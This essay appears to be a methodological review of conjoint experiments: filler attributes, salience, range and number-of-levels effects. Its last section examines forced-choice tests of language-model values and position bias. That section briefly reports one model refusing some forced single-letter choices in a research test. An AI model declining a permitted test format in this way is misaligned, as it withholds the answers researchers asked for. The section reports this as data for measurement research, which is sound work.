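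Chance alone would produce most of what the researchers found. Ten of the 11 groups saw filler attributes. If a filler has no effect, the probability that its ten estimated effects all have the same sign is 1 in 512. Even if its true effect equals one standard error in every group, there is a more than 80 per cent chance that at least one sign will differ.

The groups with few fillers are especially uninformative. About 283 people saw a single filler, drawn at random from 18, so only about 16 people saw each one. The standard error for a two-level filler in that group should be around five points. If all 18 fillers had no effect, about one would still appear more important than the king bed, which had an AMCE of 9.2 points in the same group. Ranks computed this way will vary from group to group regardless of how respondents behave.

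One core attribute shows a similar pattern. The AMCE of a room on the 20th floor was 4.0 points with no fillers, −0.1 with four and 4.0 with ten. That sequence is too weak a basis for a theory, and there is even less data on the minor attributes.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the effects of the view and the wireless charge keep their direction and remain important, and neither has enough data to say much about closets. The hotel data don't establish a change in signs or ratios, the third diagnostic pattern, which would point to masking or altered trade-offs. But the teams' advice conflicts. Bansak and colleagues would let researchers add attributes freely to reduce masking, while Fu and Li warn that even an irrelevant attribute can distort the results by surprising the respondent. The candidate experiment favours Bansak and colleagues' advice,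 since 35 irrelevant and rather surprising attributes did only moderate damage to the results.

### An experiment with two to ten attributes

Fu and Li also ran their own experiment in September 2023. They recruited 1,200 US respondents through Lucid, an online survey platform, and each judged six pairs of presidential candidates. One group saw only gender and age. A second also saw education and position on taxing the rich, a third saw race and income as well, and a fourth saw religion and military service on top of those. The fifth group saw all ten attributes, including position on same-sex marriage and number of children.

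The published gender effects are 0.15, 0.10, 0.03, −0.08 and −0.02. According to the supplementary tables, these are differences in ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, not changes in the probability of being chosen, so a man in the two-attribute group scored 0.15 points more than a woman. The same tables give the penalty for being 75 rather than 40, which Fu and Li say little about. Standard errors are in brackets.

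| Attributes shown | Male rather than female | Aged 75 rather than 40 | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 (0.063) | −1.340 (0.101) | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0.098 (0.068) | −0.830 (0.107) | 4.6% |
| 6 | 0.031 (0.067) | −0.566 (0.107) | 2.5% |
| 8 | −0.081 (0.071) | −0.551 (0.112) | 1.9% |
| 10 | −0.018 (0.069) | −0.394 (0.110) | 1.8% |

Only the first gender effect is distinguishable from zero. The two negative values are within 1.2 standard errors of zero, so they are not evidence that respondents came to prefer women.

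Fu and Li fitted a line through the five gender effects and reported a fall of 0.0148 points per attribute. I can reproduce that slope only by treating the two negative effects as positive, so the line describes the size of the effect regardless of its direction. This probably explains why they found the eight-attribute effect surprisingly large. The uncertainty in the five estimates implies a standard error of 0.0105 for the slope, about twice the 0.0054 they reported. Their figure is smaller because the five estimates happen to lie unusually close to the line. With the larger standard error, the slope can't be distinguished from zero.

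Keeping the signs strengthens their case, because the fall is then 0.026 points per attribute, about 2.5 standard errors from zero. But a discrepancy in the tables makes even this result uncertain. The tables list 30,205 ratings, whereas 1,200 people rating two candidates in each of six pairs would produce 14,400. If the extra rows are duplicates, the true standard errors are about 1.45 times as large, and the trend is only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

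The age penalty is much better evidence that effects shrank. It fell by 71 per cent between the shortest and longest descriptions, far more than sampling error could produce even with the larger standard errors. Fu and Li had registered the prediction that both age and gender effects would shrink, so they didn't pick out the pattern afterwards. The reward for supporting higher taxes on the rich also fell, from 0.83 points with four attributes to 0.33 with ten, while the age penalty went from 0.83 to 0.39. Both shrank by roughly the same proportion, as they would if weights were diluted or noise grew.

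Masking is another possible explanation, because every group received its extra attributes in the same order, so the effect of adding more attributes can't be separated from the effect of which ones were added. Someone who sees only a candidate's age and gender may guess at the candidate's politics, and has less to guess once the tax position appears. The age penalty fell most when the tax position was added. Bansak and colleagues avoided this problem by screening their filler attributes. Fu and Li could have reduced it by drawing the additional attributes at random for each respondent.

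The fixed rating scale might also account for some of the decline, if respondents fitted more information into the same ten points. But that alone wouldn't explain why the displayed attributes together accounted for a smaller share of the variation in ratings as their number rose. Disagreement between respondents could explain this. For example, the preferences of voters who favour and oppose same-sex marriage partly cancel out in an average effect, and a regression that pools these voters counts their disagreement as noise. Estimates for separate groups of voters would show whether this happened.

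### Comparing 67 earlier experiments

Fu and Li looked for the same trend in 67 candidate-choice experiments that Susanne Schwarz and Alexander Coppock had assembled to study the effect of gender. They used a meta-regression, which treats each experiment as one data point and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The estimated size of the gender effect fell by 0.29 percentage points with each additional attribute, with a standard error of 0.09. The fitted line drops from 4.0 points with two attributes to 1.7 with ten.

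This comparison uses far more data than the five groups, and its outcome is a choice or an answer converted into one, so the earlier arithmetic applies again. As the number of attributes rises from two to ten, the effect falls to about 47 per cent of its original size for the equal-weights guest and to 42 per cent on the fitted line. Real attributes of candidates aren't equally important, so the two figures are close partly by luck, but a decline of this size can occur without any change in attention.

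The experiments also differ in country, date, respondents and format (some are vignettes, which describe candidates in a short text). Researchers who study gender may choose short descriptions that make it prominent, while those with other interests may include it among many attributes. Fu and Li again used the absolute values of the effects, which inflates the effects from imprecise experiments, since errors in either direction count as positive. If the experiments with few attributes were also less precise, some of the slope would be an artefact. Fu and Li report that removing outliers and the few negative estimates didn't change the result, but removing negative estimates doesn't correct this bias.

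### What people looked at

Unlike these experiments, an eye-tracking experiment at Duke University in July 2019 recorded where respondents looked. Its 122 participants each made 120 choices between presidential candidates, using tables that described two or three candidates by five, eight or eleven attributes. Every participant saw all six formats in random order. Party and gender always appeared, and the researchers drew the other attributes at random.

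In the smallest table, with two candidates and five attributes, participants looked at 71 per cent of the cells, or about 7 out of 10. In the largest, with three candidates and eleven attributes, they looked at more cells in total but a smaller share, 45 per cent, or about 15 out of 33. They tended to look more at the attributes that had more influence on their choices, though the link was modest. When the researchers ranked the attributes by glances and by influence for each person and format, the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.32, and 81 per cent of the correlations were positive.

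People's choices changed less than how they read the attributes. The table compares the smallest and largest formats, with AMCEs in percentage points and 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Candidate's attribute | 2 candidates, 5 attributes | 3 candidates, 11 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly supports rather than opposes gun control | 52 (40–65) | 46 (39–53) |
| Strongly supports rather than opposes taxes on the wealthy | 41 (29–54) | 46 (39–53) |
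| Democrat rather than Republican | 16 (12–20) | 10 (7–13) |

Of the participants, 86 per cent were Democrats or leaned that way, and most cared a great deal about these policies, which makes the stability of the policy effects less surprising. Adding weaker attributes would do little to the policies' AMCEs, as with price for the hotel guest who puts price first. The comparison also combines two changes, since adding a third candidate changes the arithmetic of the choice as well as the amount of text.

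Party is the exception, and masking is a likely cause. In a five-attribute table, party and gender left room for only three other attributes, so participants often had to guess a candidate's position on guns or taxes from the party label. With eleven attributes, they could read every position, so the party effect would fall even if nobody's attention or priorities had changed.

The eye movements count somewhat against Fu and Li's account of attention but don't refute it. Their model assumes that respondents consider the attributes they are shown, whereas the Duke participants ignored many of the cells. If people skip attributes they don't care about, adding such attributes may not reduce the weight they give to the rest. But eye movements can't measure these weights, because a participant may look at a cell and disregard it, or take in a neighbouring cell without looking directly at it.

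More recent work has taken up questions other than how many attributes respondents can handle. Bansak and Jenke (2025), in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, examined how unusual combinations of attribute levels affect respondents' attention and behaviour. The abstract of Fu and Li's 2026 revision presents a formal theory and doesn't mention their experiments.

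## How does the contrast between levels change people's choices?

An attribute may count for more or for less when its levels differ sharply, even if the test always shows the same attributes. Economists have several theories about this, which predict effects in different directions. Experiments on shopping decisions show that contrast matters. The evidence from conjoint experiments is weaker, partly because changing the levels also changes the average marginal component effects (AMCEs), even when a respondent's weights stay the same.

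### The salience model

A *salience effect* is a change in the weight people give an attribute, caused by how much its levels stand out in the comparison. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, illustrate it with a shopper choosing between an Australian shiraz at $10 and a French syrah at $20. The shopper thinks the syrah is 50 per cent better, but it costs twice as much, so the shopper buys the shiraz. At a restaurant, the shiraz costs $50 and the syrah $60, and the shopper orders the syrah. The syrah costs $10 more in both places, but the difference is less noticeable when both bottles are expensive.

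In the model, the shopper compares each level with the average for that attribute across the options. Fu and Li, who apply the model to conjoint experiments, suggest this measure of how much a level *x* stands out from the average:

$$\sigma = \frac{|x-\bar{x}|}{\bar{x}}$$

In the shop, the average price is $15 and each wine is $5 away from it, so the score for price is 5/15, or 0.33. If the wines' qualities are 1 and 1.5, the score for quality is 0.20, so price stands out more. In the restaurant, the score for price drops to 5/55, or 0.09, so quality stands out more. Bordalo and colleagues use a slightly different formula, but price still stands out more in the shop and quality in the restaurant.

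The shopper then ranks the attributes by these scores and discounts the lower ranks. If α is an attribute's ordinary weight and *r* its rank, its new weight is

$$w_k = \frac{\alpha_k\,\delta^{\,r_k-1}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,\delta^{\,r_j-1}}$$

The discount δ lies between 0 and 1. When δ is 1, salience has no effect, and when it is near 0, the shopper considers almost only the attribute that stands out most. These weights sum to one, as in Fu and Li's version, rather than to two as in the original, but this doesn't change which option the shopper chooses.

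### How an improvement can reduce a lead

Suppose a guest compares two hotel rooms on view and comfort. The attributes have equal ordinary weights, and δ is 0.5. Rooms A and B both score 1 for view, while A scores 9 for comfort and B scores 6. The hotel then improves A's view to 1.6.

| A's view | What stands out | Weight of view | Weight of comfort | Value of A | Value of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
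| 1 | comfort (0.20 against 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 2.0 |
| 1.6 | view (0.23 against 0.20) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4.07 | 2.67 | 1.4 |

Improving A's view has reduced A's lead because it shifts weight away from comfort, where A has its big advantage. If both weights had stayed at one half, the lead would have grown from 1.5 to 1.8.

The change is abrupt because only the ranking matters. *Choice with Endogenous Categorization* (2020) describes the model as switching between sets of weights, depending on which attribute is salient. Here the switch happens when A's view score reaches 1.5. A leads by almost 2.17 just below that score and by 1.33 just above it. A doesn't regain its original lead of 2.0 until its view score reaches 2.5.

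A still wins, so the guest's answer doesn't change in a forced choice without noise. With the logistic noise used earlier, the probability of choosing A falls from 88 to 80 per cent.

The improvement can switch the choice from A to B only if B is better on another attribute. Suppose the test also shows breakfast, on which A scores 1 and B scores 2.2, and all three attributes have equal ordinary weights. Breakfast stands out most both before and after the improvement, so its weight stays at 4/7. Before the improvement, comfort has a weight of 2/7 and the view 1/7, and A wins 3.29 to 3.11. Afterwards, comfort and the view swap weights, and B wins 2.40 to 2.31. A guest with fixed equal weights would choose A both times.

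Fu and Li use this mechanism to argue that an attribute's effect can have one sign in an experiment and the opposite sign in real life. Their illustration and proof make reversals look easier than they are, because Fu and Li assume that only the altered profile's weights change. Under the formula above, if A's weights change, B's must change too, because two profiles are always equally far from their average on each attribute, so the attributes rank in the same order for both. If only A's weights changed in the two-attribute example, B would keep its value of 4.33 while A dropped to 4.07, and A would lose despite being at least as good as B on both attributes.

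The breakfast example shows that a choice can reverse, but one reversed choice doesn't necessarily reverse the AMCE, because a better view may still make an option more likely to be chosen in most other pairs. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, Fu and Li say only that the two directions "need not coincide".

### Does a wider range make an attribute count for more?

Changing the range of levels can change which attribute appears most important, even if the weights are fixed. Suppose a guest would pay exactly HK$400 for a harbour view. If the test uses prices of HK$2,000 and HK$2,300, the view decides every choice in which only one room has it. The view then has an AMCE of 50 points, and the lower price has one of 25. If the higher price is HK$2,500 instead, the two AMCEs swap, because the price difference is now more than HK$400. A separate, psychological question is whether changing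 the price range also changes how much the guest would pay for the view.

Two theories predict opposite effects. In the focusing theory of Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013), people focus more on an attribute when the options differ more on it. Each dollar matters more when prices are far apart, so the guest would pay less than HK$400 for the view. In the relative thinking theory of Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2021), each dollar matters less when prices are far apart, because a difference of HK$300 seems small when prices vary by thousands. The guest would then pay more than HK$400.

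In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) tested these predictions in a laboratory by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Participants bought more when price increases widened the range of prices, as relative thinking predicts. Somerville estimates that the average participant would pay around 17 per cent more when the choice included a seemingly irrelevant option.

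The direction of the effect may depend on how complicated the choice is. In another laboratory experiment, people chose between tasks that required real effort, and the ranges of the attributes varied in both simple and complex choices. In simple choices, people gave an attribute less weight when its range was wider, as in relative thinking. As the number of attributes grew, the pattern reversed and people gave more weight to large differences. They also did this under time pressure. If the same is true of conjoint experiments, widening the price range could make each dollar count for less in a test with two attributes and for more in a test with ten.

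But the range can't be the whole explanation. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, started with a choice that already contained a decoy, an option meant to make another option, the target, look better. They then added a second decoy whose levels lay within the existing range. If only the range affected the weights, the relative popularity of the original options should have stayed the same, but the target's share fell.

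These experiments also changed which options were available, whereas most conjoint tasks contain just two profiles. In the model from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), hard trade-offs make choices between two options noisier without biasing them, and systematic distortions such as decoy effects appear only when there are more than two options.

In the model, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in total value divided by the options' dissimilarity, which is the sum of their differences on each attribute. Suppose Room A is 2 points better than Room B on the view and 1 point worse on price. It is 1 point better overall, and the differences add up to 3, so the ratio is 1/3. If A is instead 6 points better on the view and 5 points worse on price, it is still 1 point better overall, but the ratio is only 1/11, so the guest will choose B by mistake more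 often. In Shubatt and Yang's data, people gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions 15 percentage points more often when the trade-off was hardest than when it was easiest.

This kind of noise can look like relative thinking. If a researcher doubles every difference between two rooms, the ratio stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities. An ordinary logit model assumes that bigger differences produce more consistent choices, so its estimated coefficients would all be half as large, and the ratios between them wouldn't change.

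A researcher could also help distinguish the theories by adding the same amount to both prices. The range stays the same, so focusing and relative thinking predict no change. In the basic salience model, price should matter less, as it does in the restaurant. But Bordalo and colleagues extend the model to include the prices buyers expect, and in that version a surprising increase can make price stand out more. The higher prices would therefore have to seem normal to respondents.

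### Candidates with similar levels

Fu and Li tested their salience argument in November 2023, two months after their experiment with two to ten attributes. They again recruited 1,200 US respondents through Lucid, but each person judged five pairs of candidates instead of six. For age, income, education, number of children, and positions on taxes and same-sex marriage, the two candidates could have only neighbouring levels. For example, a 52-year-old could be paired with someone aged 40 or 60, but not 75.

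The results are in points on the 1 to 10 rating scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Attributes shown | Male rather than female | Aged 75 rather than 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 (0.10) | −0.86 (0.21) |
| 4 | 0.10 (0.10) | −0.32 (0.21) |
| 6 | 0.15 (0.11) | −1.02 (0.23) |
| 8 | 0.10 (0.10) | −0.39 (0.21) |
| 10 | 0.27 (0.11) | −0.10 (0.24) |

The November results are weak evidence that reducing contrast prevented the gender effect from changing sign. Fu and Li emphasise that the sign no longer changes, but the September results hadn't established that it did.

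The change in the average gender effect is more striking. Across the five groups, it rose from 0.04 points in September to 0.22 in November, a difference of about three standard errors. Salience could explain this rise, because if large gaps in age and income had drawn weight away from gender, narrowing those gaps would restore some of that weight.

However, the November experiment was a separate wave with different respondents, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to wide or narrow gaps. The November results also include only two races and two religions, compared with three of each in September. Any of these differences could have contributed to the larger gender effect.

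The theory also doesn't determine how much gender should stand out, because its formula requires numbers, and "male" and "female" have no average. A researcher could assign a score to the contrast between a man and a woman, but the score would be arbitrary, and it would determine whether gender stands out more or less than a 20-year age gap. Positions on taxes have the same problem.

Even where the formula applies, neighbouring levels aren't always similar. Allowing only neighbouring pairs lowers the largest age contrast from 0.30 to 0.13. But the two highest incomes, $210,000 and $5.1 million, are neighbours with a contrast of 0.92, so the low-contrast experiment still included pairs of candidates with very different incomes.

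Age doesn't provide a clearly better test, even though its levels are numbers and the design narrowed the gaps between them. The average penalty for being 75 rather than 40 fell from 0.74 points to 0.54, but the difference is less than two standard errors. The drop also has a simpler explanation. In November, a 75-year-old always faced a 68-year-old, and a 40-year-old always faced a 52-year-old. If people rate candidates partly by comparing them, a 75-year-old will look less old beside a 68-year-old, even if the weight people give to age stays the same.

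The September data would allow a fairer test. The age gaps in those pairs were random, so a researcher could compare the gender effect in pairs of similar ages with the effect in pairs of very different ages. Both estimates would come from the same people, and chance alone determined which pairs they saw.

### The number of levels

An attribute can also appear more important because the researcher divides its range into more levels. Marketing researchers have studied this *number-of-levels effect* since at least the early 1980s. They usually measure an attribute's importance as the gap between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these gaps across all attributes.

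Part of the effect is arithmetic. When rooms cost either HK$2,000 or HK$2,800, the earlier hotel guest who puts price first and the view second had AMCEs of −50 points for the higher price and 25 for the harbour view. If the researcher adds prices of HK$2,250 and HK$2,500 and makes all four equally likely, the two rooms cost the same in 25 per cent of tasks instead of 50, so the view decides fewer choices. The view's AMCE falls to 12.5 points, while the AMCE of the highest price compared with the lowest goes from −50 to −75. Price now appears six times as important as the view instead of twice as important, although the guest follows the same rule.

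The same thing happens when people rank options. If this guest ranks every combination of price and view, price's share of the importance rises from two thirds with two prices to six sevenths with four. *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes* describes a test in which first-year MBA students ranked hypothetical summer jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups, which differed in the number of levels for two of the job attributes and in how the answers were collected.

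Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels*, found the problem just as strong with ratings as with rankings. Ratings should be less vulnerable, since a respondent can give two similar jobs almost the same score, so the arithmetic of rankings can't be the only cause.

The effect can be large. In an experiment that compared five measures of importance, adding two intermediate levels changed the conjoint estimates about as much as tripling the attribute's range. The extra levels affected only two of the measures, while the wider range affected all five. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that people spread their impressions and answers evenly over the available scale. For example, someone who sees four salaries may treat them as evenly spaced, whatever the actual amounts.

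Attention may also contribute to the effect. *Attentional Contrast during Sequential Judgments* (De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski, 2008) identifies contrast between successive judgments as one source. An attribute with more levels can produce this contrast more often because its level changes more often between profiles. With two equally likely levels, it changes from one profile to the next half the time, and with four, three quarters of the time.

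The way a researcher divides up the attributes could also affect choices, for similar reasons. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster use salience theory to explain why insurers can make a policy seem more valuable by splitting the risk it covers into several smaller risks. In a hotel test, listing the pool, gym and sauna separately might likewise give them more weight than grouping them as "leisure facilities".

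### Odd combinations of levels

Randomly assigning attributes sometimes produces strange profiles, such as a doctor who never went to medical school. If surprising information attracts attention, these profiles could distort the weights. Bansak and Jenke tested this in the summer of 2022 with 147 people from Duke University's research pool, using an eye tracker that recorded their gaze 60 times a second.

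Each participant made 60 choices between political candidates and 60 between immigrants, with eight attributes per profile. Each set of 60 was split into four blocks of 15. One block had no odd combinations, one had unusual but possible ones, such as a female construction worker, and one had implausible ones. The fourth mixed both kinds, and the chance of seeing at least one odd combination in it was 72 per cent for candidates and 79 per cent for immigrants. The researchers randomised the order of the attributes so that none would benefit on average from its position, but kept the order fixed within each block so that participants could learn the layout.

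The odd combinations had little effect on what people looked at. When the number of odd combinations in a profile rose by one standard deviation, total attention to the profile changed by less than 0.04 standard deviations. Attention to the attributes involved changed by at most 0.16 standard deviations, and the direction varied. The AMCEs did not change systematically either, whether Bansak and Jenke compared profiles within a block or compared the blocks with each other.

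The blocks did differ where the researchers had replaced one attribute with another that mattered more, such as the candidate's views on gun control instead of the retirement age. The new attribute had a larger effect and the others had smaller ones. The arithmetic of forced choice would produce this result even if the weights people gave the attributes had not changed.

About two thirds of the participants were students and 79 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the sample wasn't typical of the United States. Bansak and Jenke argue that people in a laboratory probably concentrate harder than online respondents, so they should have been more likely to react to odd profiles.

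Their results count against Fu and Li's concern that surprising information will distort a test, at least when the surprise comes from how levels are combined. They are less informative about the salience model, which depends on how much two profiles differ on the same attribute. "Doctor" and "high school education" are both ordinary levels, and combining them in one profile can be surprising without increasing the contrast with the other profile on either attribute.

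## Which tests of AI values rely on forced choices, and what does forcing a choice do?

Many tests of what language models value make the model pick one of two options. These range from the name of a quality to a full description of a car accident, and the less they describe, the more the model has to infer. Forcing a choice adds to the difficulty because a model with no preference must still pick an option. Some models give the same letter regardless of which option it labels, and researchers disagree about whether this reflects indifference.

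### Names of qualities

Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities, each given only as a phrase such as "regard for self as effective and useful", come from five psychological questionnaires about how people see themselves. Yazan asked about each of the 496 possible pairs in both orders and in eight versions of the question. The versions varied who would receive the update, who would choose it, and whether improving one quality would reduce the other. The four models gave 31,744 responses in total.

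A quality's score is the share of its 31 pairings that it won. In the basic version, honesty won 84.3 per cent on average and pride 9.7 per cent. If swapping the order of the two qualities changed the answer, Yazan gave each quality half a win. The answer changed in nearly half the pairs for two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B.

A score near 50 per cent can mean that a quality was chosen in half its pairings or that the answers depended mostly on the order in which the qualities were presented. Qwen's score for honesty was 50.0 when improving one quality would not reduce the other and 77.4 when it would. Yazan interprets the rise as a refusal to give up honesty for another quality, but it could also mean that the new wording made Qwen less sensitive to order.

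In conjoint terms, these options have attributes but no levels, so the model doesn't know how much honesty it is supposed to have already or how much the update would add. A person who values health and money equally might choose either one, depending on which they lack. Yazan suggests that the models may have ranked self-esteem last because they treated their own as sufficient. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 5's score for pride rose from 17.7 to 37.1 when the update was for another assistant. The scores measure which qualities a model would pick for an update, which may differ from how much it values them.

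### One-line outcomes and exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between outcomes, each described in a sentence. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers turned the models' choices into exchange rates in four steps.

First, they show the model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they ask each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, then record how often the model picked each outcome.

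Second, they fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is

$$\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the two variances add up to 1, an outcome chosen over its rival 84 per cent of the time has an average utility one unit higher. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers ask about a random sample and then add pairs whose utilities look close. They check the fitted utilities against choices they left out of the fitting.

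Third, they include outcomes that differ in quantity, such as different numbers of lives saved, and fit a curve for each good *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

Finally, they find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope *a*, the number of units of *Y* that match one unit of *X* is

$$e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist.

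Small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates, because the formula divides the difference by the slope and then takes an exponential. If the slope *a* is 0.5 and the two goods differ by 1.15 units of utility, the rate is ten to one. The same difference gives about three to one with a slope of 1, and a hundred to one with a slope of 0.25. A model that responds weakly to the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly favours one country. The formula also magnifies estimation errors. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.35 in the utility difference doubles or halves the rate. If the two goods have different slopes, the rate changes with the quantity, so a rate of ten to one holds only at a particular quantity.

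A one-line outcome also leaves out many details. "You receive a car" doesn't give the car's age or condition. A sentence about saving lives in Pakistan may not give the people's ages, what threatened them, or whether anyone else would have helped. The prompt calls the options observations and asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, so the task includes inferring what the options leave out.

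If the model infers facts such as age from the country, masking affects the exchange rate. For example, a preference for saving younger people could make lives in Pakistan count for more than lives in the United States, where the population is older. That preference couldn't explain the higher value of Japanese lives, because Japan's population is older still.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages or changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels. The utilities are therefore less likely to be an accident of wording, but the translated outcomes leave out the same facts as the originals. A better test would state the same ages and the same danger in both options, as in the earlier check for masking.

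### Full profiles

The Moral Machine experiment asked 2.3 million people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and collected 39.61 million choices, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 such scenarios each. The scenarios vary nine factors: the characters' age, gender, social status, fitness, species and number, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to spare them.

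These descriptions leave a model less to infer than a one-line outcome does, although it may still assume other facts, such as whether someone has children. Takemoto calculates an AMCE for each factor and measures the overall distance between the model's nine AMCEs and the human ones. A tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21 per cent, and size explained half the variation on a logarithmic scale.

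However, this distance depends on both a model's priorities and how consistently it chooses. The human AMCE for sparing younger rather than older people is 0.49. A model that ignores age has an AMCE of 0, which is 0.49 from the human value. If every relevant scenario sets younger people against older ones, a model that always spares the younger has an AMCE of 1, which is 0.51 from the human value. The two distances are almost the same, although only the second model favors younger people, as humans do.

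*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models in earlier Moral Machine work had exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences. Small models' preferences may also have looked unlike people's because the models answered at random or followed the order of the options. If so, some of the closer match to people in larger models could come from more consistent answers rather than more human priorities.

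Some tests use whole texts as options, so the model has to judge the attributes for itself. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two responses to the same request, using 50,013 pairs. They separately asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail, and estimated how much each attribute influenced a model's choices.

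With two models excluded for severe position bias, the rest agreed on 85.9 per cent of attribute comparisons even when they chose different winners. This suggests that much of their disagreement is about priorities. But they agreed only 64.2 per cent of the time on factual accuracy, so differences in how they perceive the options also matter. Researchers who use one-line outcomes could similarly ask models what they assume about each option.

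### When "equal" is an allowed answer

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models don't have to choose. The researchers ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models in two ways. To measure *stated preferences*, they asked the model to compare two values in the abstract. To measure *revealed preferences*, they asked it to choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, then inferred the ranking from the values behind each action. In the expanded version of each test, the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

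When the models could give these neutral answers about their stated preferences, they did so in 48.2 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. A forced-choice test would have recorded a preference in every comparison.

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 1 when the orders match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

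| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| forced | forced | varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | forced | much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | neutral answers allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues discard the neutral answers before ranking the values. They argue that this improves agreement in the second row by removing weak stated preferences. The remaining comparisons are presumably those where the model's preferences are clearest, so the higher correlation doesn't show that its whole ranking predicts its behaviour.

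In the third row, too few non-neutral answers may remain to produce a reliable ranking. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model gives a neutral answer to 90 per cent of them, only 12 are left, and each value appears in 1.5 comparisons on average. A correlation near zero would then be weak evidence that the model acts against its stated values. Mahajan and colleagues also consider the correlation unreliable when neutral answers are this common.

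The two neutral answers also mean different things. "Equal" expresses indifference, while a model that answers "depends" may have a clear preference once it knows the circumstances. "Depends" is a reasonable answer when the question only names two values. Qwen3-8B mostly answered "depends", whereas Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70 per cent of the time. Neither answer proves that a model has no preference, since it may have learned in training to avoid taking sides.

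Models sometimes refuse to choose even when the test doesn't allow it. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, posed 18 dilemmas to nine models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3 per cent of the forced choices when they accessed it directly. It objected, for example, that answering with a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. In a later run it refused 85 of 720 times, but never after the researchers added general instructions like those software agents receive. Text unrelated to the dilemma can therefore affect whether this model appears to have a preference.

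### Indifference or position bias?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference between two options by picking the same position each time. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They conclude that averaging over both orders correctly records indifference as a 50–50 preference. They also found that averaging made their utility models better at predicting other choices.

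The example shows that position doesn't override a strong preference. But the improved predictions don't show whether indifference or bias causes the order effect. The utility model has no term for position, so averaging across orders should improve its fit either way.

Averaging can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers *x* to *y* with strength *v*, and the first position adds a pull of *c*. With the logistic noise used earlier, it picks *x* with probability σ(*v* + *c*) when *x* comes first and σ(*v* − *c*) when *x* comes second. If *v* is 1 and *c* is 2, these probabilities are 95 and 27 per cent. Their average is 61 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if there were no pull. The average still favours *x* but understates the preference. Without noise, the model would always pick the first option, so the average would be 50 per cent.

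Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, average the log-odds instead of the choices. In the example, the log-odds of picking *x* are 3 in one order and −1 in the other, so their average is 1, the true strength of the preference. This works only if the researcher can estimate the probabilities and the effect of order is the same for every pair.

A small improvement to one option would help distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, $3,100 should beat the car in both orders. If the first position is worth $2,000 to it, it will keep answering "A" until the offer reaches about $5,000. The published example shows only that the switch happens somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000. A model might also ignore small improvements because it can't compare the options, so it would help to see whether it answers "equal"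 or "depends" when those answers are allowed.

Researchers can also check whether the pull is stronger between identical options than between different ones. A constant bias would be equally strong in both cases, but a strategy for expressing indifference should appear mainly when the options are equal.

Buchanan and Foster's results contain examples of both patterns. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, and between two identical investments. Gemma 4 31B's average pull toward one label when the investments differed would lead it to choose that label about 64 per cent of the time when they were identical. It actually chose one label almost every time, as Mazeika and colleagues' theory would predict.

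For Llama 3.1 8B, the average pull predicts 54 per cent, and the actual figure was about 58, which is closer to a constant bias. Even a small bias matters here, because this model responds so weakly to returns that being listed first is worth as much as roughly five percentage points of annual return. Identical options may also be a special case, because a model can recognise that the choice doesn't matter.

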